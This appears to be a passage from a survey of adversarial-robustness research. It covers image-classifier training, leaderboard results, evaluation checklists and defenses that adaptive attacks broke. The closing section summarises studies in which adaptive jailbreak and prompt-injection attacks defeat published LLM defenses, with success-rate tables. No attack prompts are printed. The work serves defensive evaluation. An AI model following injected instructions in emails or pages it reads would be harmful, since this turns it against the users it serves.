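| 2020 | Adversarial weight perturbation | WRN-34-10 | None | 56.17% |
| Oct 2020 | Weight averaging, larger network | WRN-70-16 | None | 57.14% |
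| Oct 2020 | The same with photographs | WRN-70-16 | Real | 65.87% |
| Mar 2021 | Generated images | WRN-106-16 | 1 million generated | 64.58% |
| 2021 | More generated images | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| 2023 | A better image generator | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A modified network design | RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 71.07% |
| 2024 | More compute, better divided | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

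The record seems to have stood since 2024. *VanillaBench*, a study published in July 2026, collected RobustBench's 98 CIFAR-10 models for this budget, and none was newer than 2024. Researchers may have run out of improvements, but they may also have lost interest in the benchmark.

### Settings, photographs and network size

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks to find out which choices matter. Their results, together with RobustBench's scores for their released models, split the fifteen-point gain between a plain baseline and their best network into three steps:

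| Step | Network | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | |
| Add 500,000 unlabelled photographs | WRN-28-10 | 58.41% | 7.6 |
| Improve the settings | WRN-28-10 | 62.76% | 4.4 |
| Enlarge the network | WRN-70-16 | 65.87% | 3.1 |

The photographs contributed about half of the gain. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with photographs also used larger batches and a quarter as many weight updates, but repeated runs varied by only about a quarter of a point. Settings such as a smooth activation function and weight averaging also helped without the photographs. A WRN-34-20 trained only on CIFAR-10 scored 52.91% with standard settings and 56.82% with the improved ones.

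Weight averaging keeps a second copy w̄ of the weights w and nudges it after every update:

w̄ ← 0.995 · w̄ + 0.005 · w.

The copy, w̄, is roughly an average of the weights over the last few hundred updates. Training continues from w, and only the finished classifier uses w̄. Because individual updates are noisy, w keeps moving around a region of low loss. The average tends to sit nearer the middle of that region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. This explanation fits the association between sharp minima and robust overfitting, but the association doesn't prove it.

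Estimates of how much averaging helps depend heavily on the baseline. Gowal and colleagues found that, without extra photographs, averaging and switching to TRADES each added about one point. The six-point gain in Pan and Yao's benchmark shrinks to about two points against Pang and colleagues' better-tuned ResNet-18.

### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights as well as the images. Before each update, the training program looks for a small change v to the weights that raises the loss on the adversarial images:

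v = the change that maximizes L(w + v), with the size of v at most a small fraction γ of the size of w.

The method computes the gradient at w + v and uses it to update the weights w. A network can do well on this objective only if its loss stays low throughout a neighbourhood of its weights, so the method steers training away from sharp minima.

With weight perturbation, a WRN-34-10 scored 56.17%. The nearest fair comparison is the 53.9% that Pang and colleagues got by tuning TRADES on a network of the same size, a difference of a little over two points. The difference is smaller when training also uses unlabelled photographs. The WRN-28-10 of *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) scored 59.53%, and one with weight perturbation scored 60.04%. Neither comparison holds every setting fixed. But if weight perturbation works mainly by reducing overfitting, it should help less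 with a larger training set, which already reduces overfitting.

### Generated images

Unlabelled photographs aren't always available, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures step by step. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best controlled test of how much these pictures help. They trained the same WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs in each run and changed only the number of generated images available. Every epoch used 50,000 images, 15,000 original and 35,000 generated, so the training time stayed the same. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

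| Generated images available | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The result in the first row is 3.6 points above Gowal and colleagues' baseline for the same architecture because of better settings. Adding a million generated images raises it by another nine points, which tuning can't explain.

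This is probably because the network has less opportunity to memorize. Without generated images, it trains on each original photograph 400 times. With a million generated images, it trains on each original 120 times and each generated image about 14 times. As the number of generated images grew, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images.

Using better generated images also improves robustness. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used a million images from an older diffusion model and reached 60.73% robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues used a newer generator with nearly the same training procedure, including the number of epochs and the batch size, and reached 63.96%. Image quality is usually measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being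 better. When Wang and colleagues ran the new generator for fewer sampling steps, raising its FID from 1.8 to 35.5, robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 57.78%, which was still higher than without generated images.

The labels of generated images matter as well as their realism. If a generator is given a class, its images already have labels. Otherwise, a classifier has to predict them. Class-conditional images with an FID of 2.48 gave 62.81%, slightly more than the 62.45% from unconditional images with a better FID of 1.96.

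It is odd that generated images help, since the CIFAR-10 generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. The generator seems to extract something from them that adversarial training doesn't. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supports this idea. It trains classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations and reports consistent gains beyond those from generated images.

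The gain from training on generated images seems to depend on the data the generator learned from. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. The second classifier also trained on a larger share of generated images, about 80% instead of 60%, but most of the difference in accuracy probably comes from the additional photographs its generator had learned from.

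### Extra data can make early stopping unnecessary

In the table of generated images, the drop from the best checkpoint to the last shrinks from nine points to nothing once there are 500,000 images. With enough data, longer training becomes useful again. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with access to 20 million generated images, and the final network scored 63.84% after 400 epochs, 65.63% after 800 and 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered even the best checkpoint's score, from 54.57% to 53.13%.

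Rice and colleagues had seen a network trained with 500,000 unlabelled photographs lose about seven points by the end of training, so the number of images isn't the only thing that matters. Wang and colleagues also used TRADES, softened labels and weight averaging, which smooths out swings between epochs. Those settings weren't enough on their own, because the run without generated images also used them and still lost nine points. Early stopping has little downside, and Wang and colleagues kept it as a precaution.

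Training on generated images made some older techniques redundant. Rebuffi and colleagues found that stronger data augmentation, such as pasting part of one image into another, improved robustness when used with weight averaging. But when Wang and colleagues trained with a million generated images, none of the five augmentation methods they tried beat ordinary cropping and flipping.

### Larger networks and a possible ceiling

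The current record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They kept most of Wang and colleagues' recipe and asked how best to spend a given amount of computation. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula of this kind:

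L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. (In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images.) Computation is proportional to N × D, and the fit implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate. Someone with four times the computation should therefore roughly double both.

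By this standard, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Most of that gain came from a better balance between network size and number of images, though generated images of slightly higher quality may have helped. They reached the 73.71% by also increasing the amount of computation.

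The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times what the record network needed, so the prediction is a very long extrapolation. The ceiling also depends on including the constant E. One of the paper's three ways of fitting the results is a plain power law, which omits E and so has no ceiling.

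A small experiment with people gives the ceiling some independent support. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of those images, averaging about 64% correct. If people got all of the other 7,371 images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

People easily recognize images that have been altered to fool an ordinary network. A robust network relies more on the shapes people use, so an attack has to alter those shapes to fool it. Bartoldson and colleagues used answers from the three people and the language model GPT-4 to judge 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's score to 79.49%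 and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The attacks probably do make some test images unreasonable, but the 10% figure is rough because the participants were a few members of the team, who also misclassified some of the unaltered images. Human error also isn't a strict limit for classifiers, since an altered image may fool a person and still contain enough of the original for a classifier to recover the label. Even if 90% is the right ceiling, the record is sixteen points below it.

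### Additions that adaptive attacks removed

Several leaderboard entries add a component to an existing robust network. MeanSparse resets small variations in a trained network's internal values to their average, on the theory that attackers exploit these variations. Another entry adds a neural ODE, a layer based on a differential equation. Each seemed to raise the score under AutoAttack until someone used an attack better suited to it, according to figures from RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 ranking.

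| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse flattens the network's response wherever it removes a variation, so the gradient there is zero. BPDA replaces that zero gradient with one an attack can use. For the neural ODE, the attack needed only adversarial examples made on the original network. All four final scores are below those of the unmodified networks, but some of the differences are so small that the safest conclusion is that the additions contributed nothing.

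The uncorrected figures are still being cited. *VanillaBench* names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% robust accuracy. That figure would put the network ahead of the one it was built from.

### What adversarial training still doesn't provide

Robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another. Scionis and colleagues attacked the same networks under several limits, including an ℓ1 limit, which caps the total size of the changes. On CIFAR-10 they set this cap at 12, enough to switch twelve colour values from one extreme to the other. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes that total about 96, but no single value can change by more than 8/255. The table gives the lower of two results on 1,000 images, one from AutoAttack and the other from their own largest mix of attacks.

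| Data | Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ (Wang and colleagues) | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 39.1% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 53.8% | 27.4% | 35.7% |

The ImageNet budgets were 4/255 for ℓ∞, 3 for ℓ2 and 40 for ℓ1. The first ImageNet network kept 39.1% accuracy against the kind of attack it had trained on and almost none against the other two. The second did much better against those two, so the drop in accuracy varies a lot between networks. Training against all three limits gave more even results on CIFAR-10, but these networks differ in other ways, so the table can't show how much accuracy was lost in exchange for the broader protection.

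Adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of blur, noise and weather, but it can reduce accuracy on some of them. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a standard CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

Adversarial training also still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* compared robust networks with published results for exactly the same architectures under ordinary training, and found average losses of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The true losses may be larger, because the ImageNet baselines use an outdated training recipe and many of the robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on extra images.

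The record CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, while the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover some of the lost accuracy. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method of this kind, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Wang and colleagues' best network has 93.25% and 70.69%, so MixedNUTS is about two points better on clean accuracy and about one point worse on robust accuracy.

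The remaining problem is how much computation adversarial training takes. The training attack adds computation to every update, and the best results also need larger networks and far more images. The record network, which only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, took more than 10²¹ operations to train. That is a few percent of what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for Llama 7B, a language model from 2023. They note that researchers who work on language models and vision-language models, which take both text and images, have questioned whether making such large systems robust is practical.

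Single-step training reduces the computation needed for small networks. On a ResNet-18, Pan's method nearly matches multi-step training with weight averaging, but both score about 23 points below the record.

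## What evaluation rules came out of this work, and did they help?

The researchers who corrected inflated robustness figures also wrote rules for avoiding them. Athalye and colleagues ended their 2018 study with three requirements: a realistic threat model, a specific claim that others can test, and an adaptive attack. A year later, Carlini and colleagues turned the mistakes they knew of into a checklist, including an item only if it would have exposed the flaw in several broken evaluations. Work on tuning by Rice and colleagues and by Pang and colleagues implies three more rules, all about the baseline.

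| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| State a precise threat model | Nobody can tell which attacks count against the claim |
| Give the data, budget and accuracy | "More robust" can't be checked against a number |
| Attack the finished defense adaptively | The attack ignores the new component |
| Check that the attack has converged | PGD stops too early, as it did for ensemble diversity |
| Plot accuracy against budget | A broken attack looks fine at a single budget |
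| Release code and weights | Mistakes in the defense or the attack stay hidden |
| Choose checkpoints on a validation set | Lucky checkpoints inflate the test score |
| Show full learning curves for every method | One method's best checkpoint competes with another's last |
| Tune the baseline as carefully as the new method | Better settings pass for a better idea |

Athalye and colleagues give 90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access as an example of a complete claim. If the inventors change a defense after testing it, they need a new adaptive attack that accounts for the change. The final attack works like a test set, which loses its value once people tune the model to it.

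A simple check for the convergence rule is to double the number of attack steps and see whether accuracy falls. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one attack took a million. An attacker with enough compute for 100 steps nearly always has enough for 1,000.

Released code saves critics a lot of work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as testing them. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to compare new defenses with the corrected results of earlier ones. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, researchers should compare their defense with the 80% figure.

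"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" warns readers not to follow its checklist mechanically. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known, does not satisfy them all.

### An imaginary defense, step by step

Suppose a team adds a layer that blurs each image by a random amount before a ResNet-18 classifies it, and trains the whole system adversarially with PGD. Using a ten-step PGD attack, the team reports 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 45% for the same training without the blur. The attacker knows the weights and how the system chooses the amount of blur, but not the amount it will choose next. Each row of the table adds one check, and all the numbers are invented.

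| Check | Blur defense | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 60% | 45% |
| Try images made against the baseline | 57% | 45% |
| Double the PGD steps until accuracy settles | 54% | 44% |
| Average each gradient over 30 random blurs | 49% | 44% |
| Count only images that survive every attack | 48% | 42% |
| Choose both checkpoints on held-out images | 48% | 47% |
| Tune the weight decay of both | 49% | 49% |

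The 60% claim fails the first check because images made against another network fool the defense more often than the white-box attack does, so the white-box attack is missing adversarial examples. More attack steps help, but a plot of accuracy against budget shows that PGD still leaves 30% accuracy at 128/255, where no classifier should keep more than 10%. The testers find that each gradient uses a single random blur. When they average over 30 blurs, accuracy falls to 49% at 8/255 and to zero at large budgets.

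The defense's six-point lead after all the attack checks comes from unequal checkpoint selection and tuning, though someone who checked only the attacks might credit the blur. The learning curves show that the baseline peaked soon after its learning rate dropped and then declined. The team used the baseline's last checkpoint but its own network's best one. Choosing both on held-out images reduces the lead to one point. The team also tuned its own weight decay but copied the baseline's from an old paper. The remaining lead disappears once both networks have good settings.

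Each score varies by about half a point by chance, so even a remaining lead of one point would have needed support from several training runs of each method.

### Testing the attack itself

The final 49% in this example is still an upper bound, because the attack behind it may have missed some adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness evaluation to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by pointing to a wrong line without disproving the theorem. Their planted-example test is meant to find that kind of error in an evaluation. It alters a network's last layer so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist for each image, and the attack used in the evaluation has to find at least 95% of them.

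The test led them to break two defenses that nobody had broken before. One was a training method with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used in its original evaluation found only 4% of the planted examples. They saw in the code that the network's batch-normalization statistics kept changing during the attack, so each step targeted a slightly different network. After they froze the statistics and raised PGD from 20 steps to 75, the attack found every planted example and reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

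The other was a detector whose inventors had tested it only with attacks on the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that fooled the classifier while copying the internal features of an ordinary image, and accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

Detectors need a second version of the test, because a detector may rarely react to the altered network and an attack that ignores the detector could still pass the ordinary version. The second version reverses the goal, so the attack has to find a planted example that the detector flags. This detector's original attack succeeded 26% of the time on the ordinary version and 63% on the reversed one.

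Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. For EMPIR, the defense in which several networks vote, the attack itself worked, but the testers had set it to move images away from the network's prediction instead of the true label, so when the network was already wrong, the attack could correct it. The test can't catch this mistake because its altered network always classifies the original image correctly. For the other defense, random guessing found more than 75% of the planted examples, so passing proved little. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random guessing then does about as well, passing is not evidence that the attack is effective.

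Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses also failed the test. An attack that finds enough adversarial examples can refute a robustness claim even if it isn't thorough, but it has to be thorough for its failure to count as evidence of robustness.

Pintor and colleagues look for trouble in the attack's own records instead. Each of their six indicators corresponds to a known failure and a repair:

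- **The gradient is zero or can't be computed.** Use BPDA.
- **The loss jumps around near the image.** Average over random changes, as in EOT.
- **The attack found an adversarial example and then discarded it.** Return the best point on the path, not the last.
- **The loss was still improving at the end.** Use more steps or larger ones.
- **The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one.** Include the whole defense in the attack.
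- **The attack fails even without a budget.** Change the loss.

The convergence indicator, for example, computes

(improvement in the best loss over the last 10 steps) / (improvement over the whole run),

and raises an alarm at 1% or more. If the loss improved by 5 in total and by 0.2 in the last ten steps, the result is 4%, and the attack should run for longer.

A surprisingly common bug made attacks discard successful adversarial examples. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. It affected 23% of the images in the original attack on k-winners-take-all.

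They used the indicators to repair the attacks on seven defenses, with 100 test images for each defense. The table also gives the better result from two runs of Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting attack in AutoAttack, without these repairs.

| Defense | Main problem found | Original attack left | Auto-PGD left | Repaired attack left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradient | 95% | 0% | 1% |
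| k-winners-take-all | Jumping loss | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Jumping loss | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Tiny steps | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Compression ignored | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 3% |

For four of the seven defenses, Auto-PGD did about as well without any diagnosis. The indicators helped with the two defenses whose losses jump and with JPEG compression, where someone had to supply a gradient for the compression step. Finding a problem is easier to automate than fixing it, and Pintor and colleagues say the last two repairs on their list are hard to automate.

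The indicators can also give false alarms. The sixth went off for all six robust networks that Pintor and colleagues took from recent papers, and they called those evaluations unreliable. One of the six was the 2019 network trained with unlabelled photographs. RobustBench's lowest known robust accuracy for it is 59.53%, and the attacks that set off the alarm had left accuracies of 59% and 55% on 100 images. The attack did get stuck when its budget was unlimited, but no one seems to have found that the score at the normal budget was badly wrong.

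### Did practice improve?

The share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues. The first two figures come from earlier studies of about ten defenses each, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. Code also became easier to get. Four of the nine defenses in the 2018 study had complete public code, while all thirteen in the 2020 study had code that was public or available on request.

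Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses. They credit the guidelines with a noticeable improvement, but Pintor and colleagues say researchers mostly neglected the guidelines because they are hard to apply. Both can be right, because it is easy to include an attack labeled "adaptive" but much harder to work out why the last attack failed.

An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows that a paper can go through the 2019 checklist item by item without fully meeting it. Several answers are good, including an attack designed for this particular model and a random search. But the entry for a precise threat model lists things the model lacks, such as a detector and a denoiser, and doesn't state a budget or what the attacker knows.

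Some later papers contain mistakes listed in the checklist. In 2022, Croce and colleagues examined nine test-time defenses and found such mistakes in the papers on two of them, both accepted at ICLR. Chen's defense adjusts a network's internal values to undo an attack. Its inventors argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible and didn't run one. In the paper on Shi's defense, a one-step attack often beat PGD, which is a standard sign of masked gradients.

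Four of the nine defenses had slightly weakened networks that were already robust. The other five did as follows on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 except for Chen's, which used 2/255:

| Defense, by lead inventor | Reported | Measured | Network without the defense | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 34.5%* | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| Alfarra | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Shi | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
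| Qian | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
| Yoon | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

*From a rebuilt version. The inventors had reported about 50%.

Alfarra's defense changes each image to make the classifier more confident in its existing prediction. Because the prediction stays the same, the defense could not have worked even in principle. The high confidence flattens the loss, which makes attacks that use gradients or scores less effective. Croce and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the predicted label, and accuracy under that attack was exactly the same with the defense as without it.

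### When an adaptive attack becomes routine

Yoon's defense is a form of purification, in which a generative model cleans an image before it goes to an ordinary classifier. Later versions add random noise meant to mask the attacker's changes, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. The noise must be strong enough to mask those changes without destroying the image.

DiffPure, the best-known version, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Its classifier had no adversarial training, yet the reported accuracy was higher than any adversarially trained network of the time had achieved without a huge set of extra images.

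An attacker may not have enough memory to compute an exact gradient, which requires storing the intermediate values from every denoising step. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which saves memory by recomputing those values with a numerical solver, but the solver's errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Other teams avoided the memory problem by using BPDA to compute the gradient as if purification left the image unchanged.

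Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a shortcut that stays closer to the real defense, removing the same amount of noise in fewer, larger diffusion steps. They computed gradients through this shorter process, averaged each over 20 random runs, took 200 PGD steps, and tested the resulting images on the full defense. When the full process fit in memory, they used its exact gradient. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255.

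| Defense | Earlier kind of attack | Accuracy left | Better gradients left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, also diffusion-based | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP, Yoon's defense | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO, which rebuilds the image with another network | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The result for Yoon's defense nearly matches the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had measured with a different attack, so it probably isn't due to one team's settings.

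BPDA was the breakthrough of 2018, but by 2021 researchers proposing defenses were routinely testing with it even when they could have computed or approximated the real gradients. AutoAttack was also a poor choice for these defenses. DiffPure kept 63.60% robust accuracy against it, almost 17 points more than against PGD with averaged gradients.

Diffusion purification kept some robustness. DiffPure raised accuracy at this budget from about 0% for an ordinary classifier to 46.84% without adversarial training, although a stronger attack could lower that figure. Lee and Kim also used their attack to look for better noise schedules, and report a version that is considerably more robust than the earlier ones.

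"Ensemble everything everywhere" appeared five years after the checklist had advised averaging over random choices. Its high score under AutoAttack also collapsed under an attack adapted to its randomness.

### The same mistake in privacy research

A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct what a classifier learned from its private training data. If a network recognizes faces, the attacker takes a separate image generator and searches for an input z that makes the network see a chosen person c:

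choose z to maximize the network's score for c on the image G(z).

Researchers then ask an independent classifier to identify the person in the reconstructed image. The more often it succeeds, the more the network leaks.

People who propose defenses often test them with the attack's published settings. In October 2026, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reported the effect of two ordinary changes to those settings, a different loss and a learning rate ten times as large. The table shows the share of reconstructions that the independent classifier recognized, for one network design and one set of celebrity photographs.

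| Defense | Standard attack | Best of the standard and adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% |

NegLS leaked more than six times as much as it had under the standard attack. The undefended network, which is the right baseline, also leaked more. Trap-MID's advantage over that baseline shrank from 42 points to less than 10, while NegLS kept an advantage of about 28 points. The increase also depends on the data, since NegLS's leakage rose only from 34.0% to 35.9% on a second set of faces.

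In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found that less leakage went with lower robust accuracy in three earlier defenses. To test this link, they introduced AT-AT, which reverses adversarial training so that the network relies on patterns people can't see. AT-AT held up as a defense, making reconstructions unrecognizable, but it also made the network easier to fool.

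The choice of classifier used for scoring can also hide leakage. For one adversarially trained network, the usual independent classifier recognized 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while a classifier that had itself been adversarially trained recognized 90.1% of them.

### Objections to the rules

Proper testing takes a lot of computation, which is especially hard for small teams. Lee and Kim's attack needs 200 × 20 = 4,000 gradients per image, each through a chain of denoising steps. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purification method, computes the full gradient by recalculating intermediate values instead of storing them, and describes the computation as heavy but worthwhile. The usual reply is that attackers aren't bound by the researchers' computing budget. Athalye and colleagues say that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

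Authors can also save money by testing fewer images. Lee and Kim used 512, which gives a standard error of about two points. That many images is plenty to reject a claim of 74% accuracy when the attack leaves 47%, but far too few to establish a gain of one point. Several of Pintor and colleagues' indicators need only ten images. If authors don't test their own defenses, probably nobody will, since Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that re-tests old defenses for every ten that propose new ones.

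Strict rules may also discourage new ideas, and Croce and colleagues concede that RobustBench's entry rules may hold back useful work. They still call test-time defenses promising, despite their results. They advise anyone testing one to check that it beats the underlying network and to include attacks that use only the predicted label. The rules restrict what a paper may claim, but an author can still publish a new mechanism with a modest robustness score. Reviewers who expect a record score are a bigger obstacle to such papers than the rules are.

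The objection to leaderboards is harder to answer. They reward robustness to small ℓ∞ changes in small photographs, but real attackers aren't limited to such changes. Someone disguising malware, for example, can change as much of the file as they like if it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues, who defend these limits as a minimum test, ask anyone who claims general robustness to also test rotations, shifts, noise and common corruptions, without training on them. That works for individual papers, but a leaderboard with a single perturbation limit gives researchers little reason to run the extra tests, even though a network trained for one kind of change can have almost no robustness to another.

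## Do the same failures appear in defenses for language models?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and a model working for someone else reads and follows them.

Researchers usually score defenses against both by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeds. A stronger attack might raise this rate, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the true one, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

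### Twelve defenses, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated twelve published defenses. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The team included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Carlini (Anthropic) and Tramèr (ETH Zürich), who had led much of the earlier work on images. The study appeared at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2026.

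| Type of defense | Defenses | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 99%, 95%, 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Uses a second model to flag attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90%, 94%, 90%, 71% |
| Relies on a hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80%*, 95% |

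*Accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as with no defense.

The earlier figures came largely from fixed lists of attacks. On the list that comes with AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and Meta-SecAlign had reported a rate of 2%.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Three of the four kinds of attack were automated, using gradients, reinforcement learning or a search run by a language model. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program tried, at least one person succeeded on each, while the program succeeded on 69%. That comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario. Of the three individuals who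 attempted all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program. On images, by contrast, people rarely compete with PGD.

The study also attacked the same models without any defense. This table shows attack success on 80 AgentDojo cases and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks / tasks | GPT-5 Mini: attacks / tasks |
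|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 74% | 75% / 72% |
| Spotlighting | 99% / 75% | 47% / 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% / 73% | 69% / 75% |
| PromptGuard | 94% / 72% | 75% / 77% |
| Model Armor | 90% / 59% | 56% / 61% |
| MELON | 89% / 58% | 71% / 66% |
| Protect AI | 90% / 39% | 81% / 42% |
| PIGuard | 71% / 39% | 49% / 54% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A defense tested on that model with those attacks would have received a perfect score even if it had no effect.

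Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness. In their own table, however, Spotlighting lowered attack success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing useful work. That drop is too large to be explained by the small sample of 80 cases, though the search program's results also vary a lot from run to run.

Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defenses by hand, and to release them in a form that other people can easily query. They say companies should tell their human testers how the defense works. They consider the automated attacks a minimum test and warn against designing defenses to beat them.

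### One attempt or many

An earlier study found the same problem in smaller models. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on 100 cases, giving the attacker full access to the model and the defense. Every defense failed in more than half of the cases. One detector caught 61% of ordinary injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

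Without a defense, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the first agent and 9% on the second. These aren't the right baselines for the adaptive results, because an adaptive attack would probably do better against an undefended agent too. The study shows that the defenses fail, but not whether an agent is better off with them. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how the defenses affect the agents' handling of harmless requests.

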